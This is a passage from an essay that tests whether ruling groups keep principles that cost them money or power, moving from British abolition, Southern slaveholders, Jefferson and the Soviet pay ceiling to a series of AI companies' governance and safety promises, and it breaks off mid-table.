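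Values mattered as well. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) compares MPs' votes in 1833 with their sources of income. Industrialists were the most hostile to slavery, and only one manufacturer in the Commons had links to a plantation. But income does not fully explain the votes. About 30% of MPs with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, compared with 7% of those with noble titles. Yet the merchants were fairly neutral, while the nobles leaned, if anything, against abolition. The industrialists also spoke more about harm and fairness than other MPs, even in debates on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who already disliked slavery and had little to lose by ending it.

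Tariffs that protected sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, or around £55 million in total, nearly three times what the slave owners received in compensation. Parliament then voted to phase out the protection, and the British bought cheaper slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. This raised demand for what slaves produced while the navy was still chasing slave ships. The conflict was partly between principles, because some supporters of free trade wanted cheap food for the poor, but voters who would not own slaves were still willing to buy from slave owners.

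### How Southern slaveholders changed their doctrine

Many leaders of the American Revolution condemned slavery while living off slave labour. Patrick Henry of Virginia admitted in 1773 that he kept slaves because it was inconvenient to live without them, and wrote, "I will not, I cannot justify it." In 1782 Virginia let owners free slaves by deed or will without the state's permission. Some owners did so at great expense. Robert Carter, one of the richest planters in Virginia, began in 1791 to free more than 450 people, and George Washington's will freed the 123 he owned.

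Virginia's free Black population grew from perhaps 2,000 in 1782 to over 30,000 in 1810, but its enslaved population also grew, to more than 390,000. Even in the 1780s, over 1,200 Virginians signed petitions defending slavery, several of which asked the legislature to repeal the new law. In 1806 the legislature made freedom much less attractive by ordering newly freed people to leave the state within a year.

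By then cotton was making slavery more profitable. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, quickly separated the fibre from the seeds, and American cotton production grew from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to around 4 million in 1860. The number of enslaved people rose from 700,000 to nearly 4 million. Virginia grew little cotton, but its planters could sell people to states that did. By the mid-1850s a strong field worker cost more than $1,200, or about $40,000 in 2020 money, according to Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought*.

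Marx wrote in *The German Ideology* that nobody could abolish slavery without the steam engine and spinning machinery. Industry did strengthen slavery's opponents in Britain, but it helped its defenders in the American South, because Lancashire's mills needed cotton. Marx himself wrote in 1847 that without slavery there would be no cotton, and without cotton no modern industry.

Virginia came closest to ending slavery in the winter of 1831–32, while Jamaica was in revolt. In August 1831 Nat Turner had led an uprising in which enslaved people killed more than fifty white Virginians, and frightened legislators spent two weeks debating whether to phase slavery out. They voted 73 to 58 against acting. The economist Thomas Dew then published an influential defence of the decision. He valued Virginia's slaves at nearly $100 million, about a third of the state's wealth, and argued that nobody could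 afford to buy their freedom.

Dew's question had no good answer. Parliament could charge the cost of emancipation to British taxpayers, and the Caribbean was a small part of their economy. In the United States in 1860, full compensation would have cost about $3 billion, around two-thirds of a year's national income. A revolt in Jamaica made British slave owners more willing to sell to their government, but Virginian owners had no comparable buyer and could still sell enslaved people to planters further south.

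In February 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". He said that in every wealthy and civilised society one part of the community had lived on the labour of another, and that slaves were better cared for than Europe's poor. Calhoun owned a plantation and dozens of people. Other Southerners had made similar arguments before him, but older politicians had more often called slavery a necessary evil they had inherited.

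Profit alone does not explain the timing, since cotton had been booming for forty years. Calhoun was speaking against petitions from Northern abolitionists, whose campaign had grown quickly in the 1830s. People can live with a guilty conscience while others leave them alone, but under attack they need a better defence, and the psychology of excuses predicts that they will find one. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office, and Southern states punished people who distributed such pamphlets. Marx expected the quarrel inside a class to disappear when the class was endangered, and in the South it largely did, partly because of intimidation.

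The Northern states did abolish slavery, beginning in 1777 with Vermont, then an independent republic. But they had much less at stake, because fewer than 10% of the half million slaves in the thirteen colonies lived in the North. Even so, as the economist Jenny Bourne describes, most of the original Northern colonies chose gradual emancipation, which kept the children of enslaved mothers in servitude for years. Here too, the people being freed bore much of the cost of emancipation. In New York, for example, a boy born to an enslaved woman after July 1799 had to work for her owner until he was 28.

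### Thomas Jefferson

Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but he owned more than 600 people over his lifetime. He seriously opposed slavery when he was young. In 1784 he proposed banning it from all the western territories after 1800, and Congress rejected the ban by a single vote. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* he wrote that he trembled for his country when he reflected that God is just. British abolitionists later quoted that line to Parliament. As president he signed the law that ended slave imports from 1808.

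That law cost Virginia's planters little, and may have helped those who sold slaves, since it kept out foreign competition. Jefferson did much less when he would have borne the cost himself. In the 1790s he calculated that births among his slaves added about 4% a year to his capital. In 1820 he wrote that a woman who had a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm. He freed two people in his lifetime and five in his will, all from the Hemings family, and most historians now think he fathered Sally Hemings's children.

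Jefferson had some excuse, since he inherited large debts from his father-in-law and Virginia's law let creditors claim people whom a debtor had freed. But he also kept spending on building, wine and books, and he died owing more than $100,000. His heirs sold 130 people from Monticello in 1827 to pay his creditors.

One episode comes close to testing Jefferson's principles apart from the financial cost of acting on them. Tadeusz Kościuszko, a Polish officer who had fought in the American Revolution, left money in the United States for Jefferson to buy and free slaves, including Jefferson's own. After Kościuszko died in 1817, Jefferson declined to carry out the will, citing his old age. Kościuszko had written several wills and his relatives were likely to sue, so the money was far from certain. But if Jefferson had been eager to free his slaves, he would presumably have tried harder to get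 it.

Edward Coles, a younger neighbour of Jefferson, asked him in 1814 to lead a campaign for emancipation. Jefferson replied that this was a job for the young, and advised Coles to stay in Virginia and look after his slaves. Coles instead took them to Illinois, freed them on the journey and gave land to each family. He had the same kind of upbringing as Jefferson and the same temptation to keep his slaves, so self-interest did not dictate the choice, though it did make choices like his rare.

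### The Soviet pay ceiling

The Bolsheviks, who became the Communist Party, came to power in 1917 committed to Lenin's written principle that officials should earn no more than workmen. When an aide raised Lenin's salary from 500 roubles a month to 800 in 1918, Lenin formally reprimanded him. In the 1920s a rule called the party maximum limited members' earnings and required them to hand over part of any income above the limit. Managers and engineers outside the party could earn much more, because the state needed their skills.

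The pay ceiling was a sacrifice for some, but it covered only money. In a country short of everything, a flat, a car or a better ration could be worth more than a salary. As early as September 1920, a party conference debated the gap between the leaders and the rank and file, and set up a commission to look into privileges in the Kremlin. The following March, sailors at the Kronstadt naval base demanded equal rations for all working people, along with free elections. The party sent troops across the ice to crush them, and at its congress that month it banned organised factions among its members.

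Stalin made the retreat from equality official doctrine. In 1931 he attacked wage levelling as foreign to socialism, and in February 1932 the party's leaders secretly abolished the cap on party members' pay. Officials were already using closed shops that sold food ordinary people could not buy. Famine killed at least five million people over the next two years. Defenders of the special shops, clinics and country houses said that people running a country had no time to queue, and these privileges lasted until the end of the Soviet Union.

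There was an honest argument for higher pay. Stalin wanted skilled workers and capable managers, and equal wages gave people little reason to train or take on responsibility. That could justify a public decision to reward good managers, but it hardly explains why the party hid both the decision and the shops. The secrecy suggests that the leaders knew what workers would think.

Before the Bolsheviks took power, the sociologist Robert Michels had described how this happens. In *Political Parties* (1911) he studied Germany's Social Democrats, who believed in democracy and had every reason to practise it. He found that a large party needs full-time officials, who come to control its money, newspapers and expertise, and that most members are too busy or too grateful to challenge them. A metalworker who has spent ten years as a party official can't easily go back to the factory, so he comes to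 treat keeping his post as part of the cause. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy. It is less rigid than the name implies, since for much of the twentieth century an American printers' union had two competing parties that regularly voted each other out, a kind of competition the Soviet party banned.

Milovan Djilas was one of the most powerful men in communist Yugoslavia until he began to criticise his colleagues' privileges, and in 1954 they removed him from office. In *The New Class*, published in 1957 while he was in prison, he argued that communist officials had effectively become owners, because they decided who could use the nation's property and who enjoyed the income from it. "Class" is a loose term for these officials, since they could not sell their posts or leave a factory to their children. These limits may explain why so many of them adapted easily to private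 property after 1991.

A ruling group can lose a principle through turnover, even if no individual member abandons it. This may partly explain how the Soviet elite's values changed. The party had perhaps 24,000 members in early 1917 and more than 700,000 four years later. Some of the newcomers cared more about a career than about revolution. In 1937–38, Stalin had many of the old Bolsheviks shot.

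Some of the original programme survived. Private fortunes did not return while the party ruled, and the economists Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top tenth of Soviet earners received about a quarter of all income, compared with nearly half in late tsarist Russia. The party also kept its principle of abolishing private farming and applied it thoroughly, which was the main cause of the famine. Its leaders thus dropped the rule that cost them money but enforced the one that took land from peasants. Collectivisation also gave the state control of the grain, so it served the leaders' interests as well as their beliefs.

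### Whether colonies lasted as long as they paid

Slepnev argues that colonial rule lasted about as long as it benefited the dominant group and ended when colonies stopped making economic sense, and that kindness or cruelty had little to do with it.

Some of the evidence supports his theory. Charles de Gaulle told the French in April 1961 that Algeria cost them more than it brought in, and France left the next year. But Algeria had become so expensive largely because Algerians had been fighting for independence since 1954. Whether a colony pays depends partly on whether its people resist, so the theory has to include their resistance as well as the rulers' financial calculations.

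In 1957 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked officials for something like a profit and loss account for each colony. They reported that the economic arguments for staying and leaving were about evenly balanced. Over the next eleven years Britain gave up nearly all its African colonies. Portugal, which was much poorer, held on until 1974, even though its African wars took as much as 40% of the state budget by the end. Its dictatorship regarded the colonies as part of the nation, and they became independent only after army officers who were tired of the wars overthrew the regime.

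Slepnev's claim that rule lasted while it paid also needs to specify whom it paid. *Imperial Measurement*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, argues that empire was very lucrative for some people but that it is not clear whether Britain as a whole gained. If that is right, taxpayers supported an unprofitable empire to benefit investors, settlers and officials. Slepnev can answer that these were the dominant group. But then his claim comes close to saying that rule lasted while the people who wanted it were strong enough to keep it, and hardly any case could count against that.

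The clearest evidence that a ruling elite can act on principle against its own interest is Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807, when the trade was profitable and growing. But conscience alone has seldom been enough, and even then it needed the help of a mass movement and a nervous Parliament.

### When principles survived

These cases differ mainly in who would have paid for the principle, and in what other people could do to those who decided.

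| Principle | Who would pay | What others could do to the people deciding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain should not trade in slaves (1807) | Mostly traders, planters and shippers | Sign mass petitions and question the elite's right to rule | Parliament ended the trade |
| Britain should free its slaves (1833) | Taxpayers and the slaves themselves | Vote MPs out, and revolt in the colonies | Parliament ended slavery and paid the owners |
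| Slavery is an evil (American South) | Slave owners, who dominated state governments | Criticise from the North, or revolt at terrible risk | Leaders redefined slavery as good and fought a war for it |
| Communists should live like workers | The officials who set the rules | Almost nothing after 1921 | Leaders secretly dropped the pay limit |

Decision-makers kept to a principle most readily when someone else would bear the loss. Few British MPs traded in slaves, whereas Southern legislators would have been freeing their own. The Quakers of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and nearby colonies were an exception. They voted in 1776 to expel members who kept slaves, and many of those members then freed slaves worth a great deal of money. No outsider forced them to, but a Quaker who refused would have lost his place in a community he valued, so his peers applied the pressure that in Britain came from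 petitioners and voters.

Pressure worked only when the people applying it had some power over those making the decision. Northern abolitionists had no votes in South Carolina, and their criticism seems to have made Calhoun and other defenders of slavery more extreme. British Dissenters wanted much the same thing as the abolitionists, but their pressure worked because they could unseat an MP.

It also mattered whether a group acted before its interest grew. Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade weakened the sugar colonies, which made the planters easier to defeat in 1833. Virginians who disliked slavery in the 1780s mostly left the problem to their children, who had much more money to lose.

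A ruling group after full automation would resemble the Soviet leaders in most of these respects. It would be giving up its own wealth, and nobody outside could force it to. Unlike them, it might be so rich that keeping the principle would cost it little. If it gave up Kaufmann and Pape's 1.78% of an economy fifty times larger than before, everyone else would receive 89 in the earlier model, more than twice the 40 they used to get. But Parliament accepted that cost under pressure, and most of it was other people's profits.

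Three countries are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, especially as the conditions tend to occur together. The South had principles that were costly to follow, weak outside pressure and a growing stake in slavery, so it is unclear which mattered most. The cases are also famous because their outcomes were so admirable or so shameful. Kaufmann and Pape say they chose Britain's campaign because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, so it can show that such sacrifices are possible but not how often ruling groups make them. Each of these elites also depended on other people's labour. Planters defended slavery because they needed cotton pickers, and machines would remove that motive. The cases therefore don't show how rulers would treat people they had no use for.

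## AI companies' promises tested against money and power

Planters and party officials depended on other people's labour. The companies now building AI may one day need very little of it, and their leaders have made many promises about how they will use that position. Some of these promises have already conflicted with the companies' interest in money or power. For each one, it helps to ask what the company promised, what it stood to lose by keeping the promise, what it did and what reason it gave. These companies still need employees, customers and investors, and courts can still punish them, so their conduct shows how leaders act when they have much less freedom than a ruling group would have after full automation.

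### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, saying they wanted to benefit humanity without having to earn a return for anyone. In 2019 they added a for-profit subsidiary to attract investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary.

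In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27% was worth around $135 billion, so the Foundation's share was about 26%.

Whether the public gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take a total of $1 trillion (an invented figure) before the nonprofit received anything.

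| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the public than the old one if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse if OpenAI comes to own a large part of the economy. The Foundation will get extra shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone, which would reduce the public's loss in the second case, but selling new shares to other investors would increase it.

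Keeping the caps would have cost OpenAI money at once. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut its 2025 investment by at least $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025), Taylor wrote that the change would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had also written to staff in May that the caps made sense when one company looked likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

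This argument is reasonable, because a company with strong competitors is unlikely to collect most of the world's income. But if the caps were never going to limit anyone's profits, investors had little reason to care about them. Investors presumably wanted the caps removed because they saw some chance of enormous profits, which is when everyone else would most need the money. OpenAI did make the change publicly and explain its reasons.

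### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI also promised that the nonprofit would stay in charge. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used that power to dismiss Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees, many of whom held valuable shares, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Two of the three outside directors who had voted to remove him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The employees had the kind of leverage that ordinary workers may lose to automation, and they used it against the board that was supposed to protect the public.

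By late 2024 Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. The company needed the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, it dropped that part of the plan, and it completed the rest of the restructuring that October. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* sets out the terms. The nonprofit alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, who must not consider shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions. A safety committee can halt a model's release even if the company's risk limits would allow it.

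OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the nonprofit has always controlled the for-profit. That is formally true, but the nonprofit kept control because two elected attorneys general could have blocked the restructuring. That control may also mean little in practice. When the restructuring took effect, the two boards had the same members apart from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who heads the safety committee. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reported that Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that Altman had picked the current board and that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen their agreement with the company if it got in the way of a share offering.

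Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors decided that Musk had known about the plans by 2021, and he had three years to sue (Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026)).

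The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its word. But the case made public Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he worried that it would be a lie to say he was committed to the nonprofit if the founders turned it into a company three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the notes out of context, and that Brockman had been deciding whether to accept Musk's terms. Musk had little credibility as a defender of the nonprofit principle, because emails from the same year show that he was willing to have a for-profit OpenAI if he controlled it. Still, the notes suggest that at least one founder clearly saw the conflict between promising a nonprofit and creating a company before a fortune was at stake.

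OpenAI has dropped other commitments with less explanation. In 2023 it promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. It dissolved the team ten months later, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received anything close to that amount. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI also removed "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Critics saw this as a confession, but Fried told Gioino that it would make little difference, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to put safety first. The loss of the computing power seems more serious, because OpenAI had promised a measurable amount and the team could not do its planned work without it.

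### From basic income to a slice of computing power

Altman's ideas about sharing AI's wealth have changed several times. He helped pay for a study that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. In 2021 he proposed an American Equity Fund that would pay every adult a dividend, financed by an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land. He suggested that companies pay the tax in shares, so that citizens would gradually become part-owners.

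In May 2024 he wondered on a podcast whether people should get "universal basic compute" instead. Each person would receive a share of the computing power that runs a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate to something like cancer research. If machines did nearly all the work, this share might be worth more than a fixed sum of money, because its value would grow with the economy. But unlike money, which people can spend with any seller, the share would only be worth something if the owners of the data centres kept the machines running and honoured people's claims.

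More recently Altman has moved back towards ownership. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and pay the returns to the public, and Altman has talked to lawmakers from both parties about sharing AI companies' equity, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*.

None of these is a promise that OpenAI could keep or break, because they all require a government to act. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) gives the company's valuation as $852 billion. At that valuation, OpenAI would owe about $21 billion a year under the 2021 tax, or roughly $80 for each American adult. Altman can recommend such a tax at no cost until a legislature takes it up.

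Noreena Hertz, who leads research on AI at UCL's Policy Lab, objects that technology leaders want governments to share out the returns while a few people keep the chips, models and platforms. Her criticism fits Musk's idea of a "universal high income" from the state, but it is less fair to Altman's 2021 plan for an American Equity Fund, under which the public would have acquired shares. She also points out that the founders have said little about who would pay people in countries without leading AI companies. Altman's fund would not have paid them.

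### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of things it would not build, which included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, or less than 1% of Google's revenue each year. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

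On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of banned uses, including weapons, from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to protect people and support national security. The post linked to the new principles but did not mention that the ban on weapons was gone. Five months later, the Pentagon gave Google and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

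Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, and in 2018 he signed a public pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. He may have sincerely changed his mind, much as Einstein did about military service. Russia had since invaded Ukraine, and by 2025 many people who had disliked arms companies in 2018 were glad that Ukraine had drones. The $200 million is also too small to explain the decision by itself, since Alphabet takes in that much revenue in about five hours.

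Google's reason only partly explains the change. If it wanted to help democracies defend themselves, it could have kept the ban, with an exception for their armed forces, and left the rule on surveillance alone. Instead it promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which commits it to much less. Google announced the revision publicly but did not say that it had dropped the promise people cared about.

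### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 to build a company that took more care over safety, so it has more to live up to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies in AI. In 2024, when the estate of the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

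In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it. But he thought the region had well over $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He also wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

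Amodei expected people to accuse him of hypocrisy. He answered that it is consistent for a company to argue that nobody should do something and then reluctantly do it once everyone else has. This is a version of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, and his rivals had already taken Gulf money. He distinguished accepting Gulf investment from building large data centres there, which he still opposed because it could give autocrats control of the hardware. He also warned that investors might gain influence by holding out the prospect of more money.

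Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that September, and Abu Dhabi's MGX helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026. Later figures cast some doubt on how badly Anthropic needed the Gulf money. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the time the company filed to sell shares, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, and the company has since committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

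He does not seem to have fooled himself, since he told his staff that the harm was real and that he would accept it. But such candour is a limited safeguard, because he was frank with employees, and the public learned of the change when someone leaked the message.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required it to pause training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safety measures ready for them. The company's leaders hoped competitors would copy the policy and governments would later write something like it into law.

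On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this with a weaker version. It promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, set itself public safety goals and try to at least match its competitors' precautions. It would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the founder responsible for the policy, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company added that the tests for dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had shown little interest in regulation, and that no company could meet some of the higher security standards alone.

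Anthropic put some of this reasoning in writing in 2023, before it had much to lose. Its policy that year allowed it, after consulting governments, to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly. By 2026, ordinary competition from other American companies was enough reason to loosen them. Pausing had also become far more expensive, since investors had just valued the company at $380 billion.

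Kaplan may still be right that the world would have been no safer if Anthropic had paused while three less careful companies carried on. But that argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors, and a promise to pause only if others do gives people outside the company little protection. Mowshowitz found the same condition in the share prospectus, in which Anthropic supports slowing AI development across the industry but will not slow down alone. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, which a company seeking investors has an obvious reason to do.

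Critics also accuse Anthropic of abandoning an earlier promise without admitting it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, says that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only second-best models and not push the technology forward. In 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as the best model available. This accusation is harder to judge than the one about the change of policy, because it rests largely on what people remember from private conversations. If the founders did make the promise, they dropped it quietly. Keeping it would also have been very costly, because few customers will pay for a second-best model.

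### The Pentagon's terms

On the day Anthropic weakened its safety policy, Amodei was in Washington refusing to give up two other limits, both on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract since July 2025 and was supplying the models for classified work. It did not allow the military to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose and gave Amodei until 27 February to agree.

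The contract was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company already taking in over $1 billion a month. Hegseth's threats were much more serious. He said he would label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which could force defence contractors to stop using its products. The label was designed for companies linked to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use a Cold War law to compel Anthropic to cooperate.

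Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth applied the label. Anthropic sued. Its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. In March a judge in California blocked much of what the government had done, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

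Pentagon officials said that they had no plans to use AI in either way, that the law already dealt with both, and that a supplier should not decide what an elected government's armed forces may lawfully do. Anthropic's admirers usually give the last point too little weight. Someone worried about a few people controlling advanced AI should feel uneasy when a chief executive overrules a government, even if he is right. Amodei could answer that he was declining to sell something, as any company may, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government can buy.

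The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic continued to support most military uses of AI. Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was that current models are not reliable enough, and he did not rule them out permanently.

Even so, this is the clearest case of an AI company keeping a promise at serious risk to itself. Anthropic had set the limits before the dispute, and it had a good excuse for dropping them, since a rival was ready to take its place. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Altman said it contained similar limits, then admitted a few days later that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and tightened the wording on surveillance.

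The refusal was also good for business, which suggests a more cynical explanation for it. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and many of Anthropic's engineers might have left if the company had given in. Its leaders may have foreseen some of these benefits. But a sacrifice should be judged by the losses that looked likely when it was made, and they could not have known that the company would survive the government's hostility, let alone reach the stock market in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

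### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic promised in 2023 to give outsiders power over its board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, who would choose a growing number of its directors and eventually a majority. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it grew out of the founders' commitment to social good.

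There was a large exception, because a big enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried thinks the exception makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will not push too far. He contrasts it with OpenAI in 2023, where the directors tried to make the company safer and, in his view, made it less safe.

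Anthropic kept its central promise of a board majority chosen by the Trust when it offered shares in November 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, although it could replace directors until the board dismissed him. This was already the arrangement in 2023, according to a company spokesperson in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

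The offering changed who can overrule the trustees. Critics had feared that investors would be able to, but the founders' special share now outvotes all the public shareholders together on general matters. Investors have therefore lost much of the veto that Fried described. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. This arrangement protects Anthropic's mission from shareholders who want higher profits, but much less from the founders if they go wrong. The employees may not restrain them, since OpenAI's employees sided almost unanimously with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's would have even more money at stake.

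The founders did give up some power, because they could have kept the right to choose the whole board. Under the prospectus, once most of them have left, their special share will disappear and the Trust will become the most powerful body in the company. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to govern competently, but he doesn't see it as focused on AI safety. The trustees have not yet publicly opposed the founders on anything important, so nobody knows what would happen if they did.

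### Fortunes promised and given

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the offering price, this would be $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. It says roughly a fifth of its shares will go to the public good once employees' gifts and the company's matching contributions are included, and about half its employees take part in the matching scheme (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*).

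The founders have sold or donated much less so far. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million. Financial Express reported that Amodei also votes another 4.6 million shares held by charitable accounts known as donor-advised funds. If he gave them those shares, he has donated about 2% of his stake. Donors to such funds cannot take the money back, but they can advise on where it goes and face no deadline for spending it.

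It would be unfair to read much into this yet, because the shares have been on the market for only a few weeks and many employees cannot sell or donate most of theirs until spring. But donors don't have to wait for a share sale. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. Given the record of the Giving Pledge, what the founders do over the next few years is worth watching, especially if their shares gain value faster than they give them away.

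Anthropic's fund is vaguer still. It will be a limited liability company, which has to disclose less than a private foundation and doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets each year. The company says it needs the flexibility, for example to pay people who lose their jobs directly. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was more an intention than an act. The OpenAI Foundation has announced plans to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting against AI's risks, and in 2026 it committed the first $1 billion to grants. A private foundation with $130 billion in assets would have to pay out about $6.5 billion every year.

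Keeping the 80% pledge would leave each Anthropic founder with about $4 billion, so it would hardly affect how any of them lived. They would not lose control of the company either. Their special voting share has no economic value, and each remaining founder gets one vote on how to use it, however many ordinary shares he or she has given away. The pledge is far more generous than what most rich people promise. It still fits the preferences of the technology founders surveyed in 2017, who were happier to share money than power.

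### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Brockman for OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement with Trump. They accepted that companies developing the most advanced models should monitor what the models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of the board (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

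Trump called the AI agreement he signed with tech leaders "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the agreement to mean that the United States will continue to let the companies regulate themselves.

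AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every leading developer was already doing all four things, and that several of the signatories had spent the month asking for stricter, binding rules. It also suggests that they are writing rules smaller competitors will struggle to afford. Both criticisms can be true, since a requirement can be free for a company that already has a safety department and expensive for one that doesn't. But the companies could not pass a law by themselves, and Trump was offering only a voluntary agreement, so refusing to sign would not have produced anything stronger. The agreement acknowledges that the measures might later become law, so the better test is what the companies do when a legislature tries to pass them. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed that it was investigating several AI companies, and it can compel their executives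 to testify.

### Which promises held

| Promise | What keeping it would cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will cap investors' profits | Billions in investment | Revised openly |
| The nonprofit will control OpenAI | Some investors' confidence | Kept after officials intervened |
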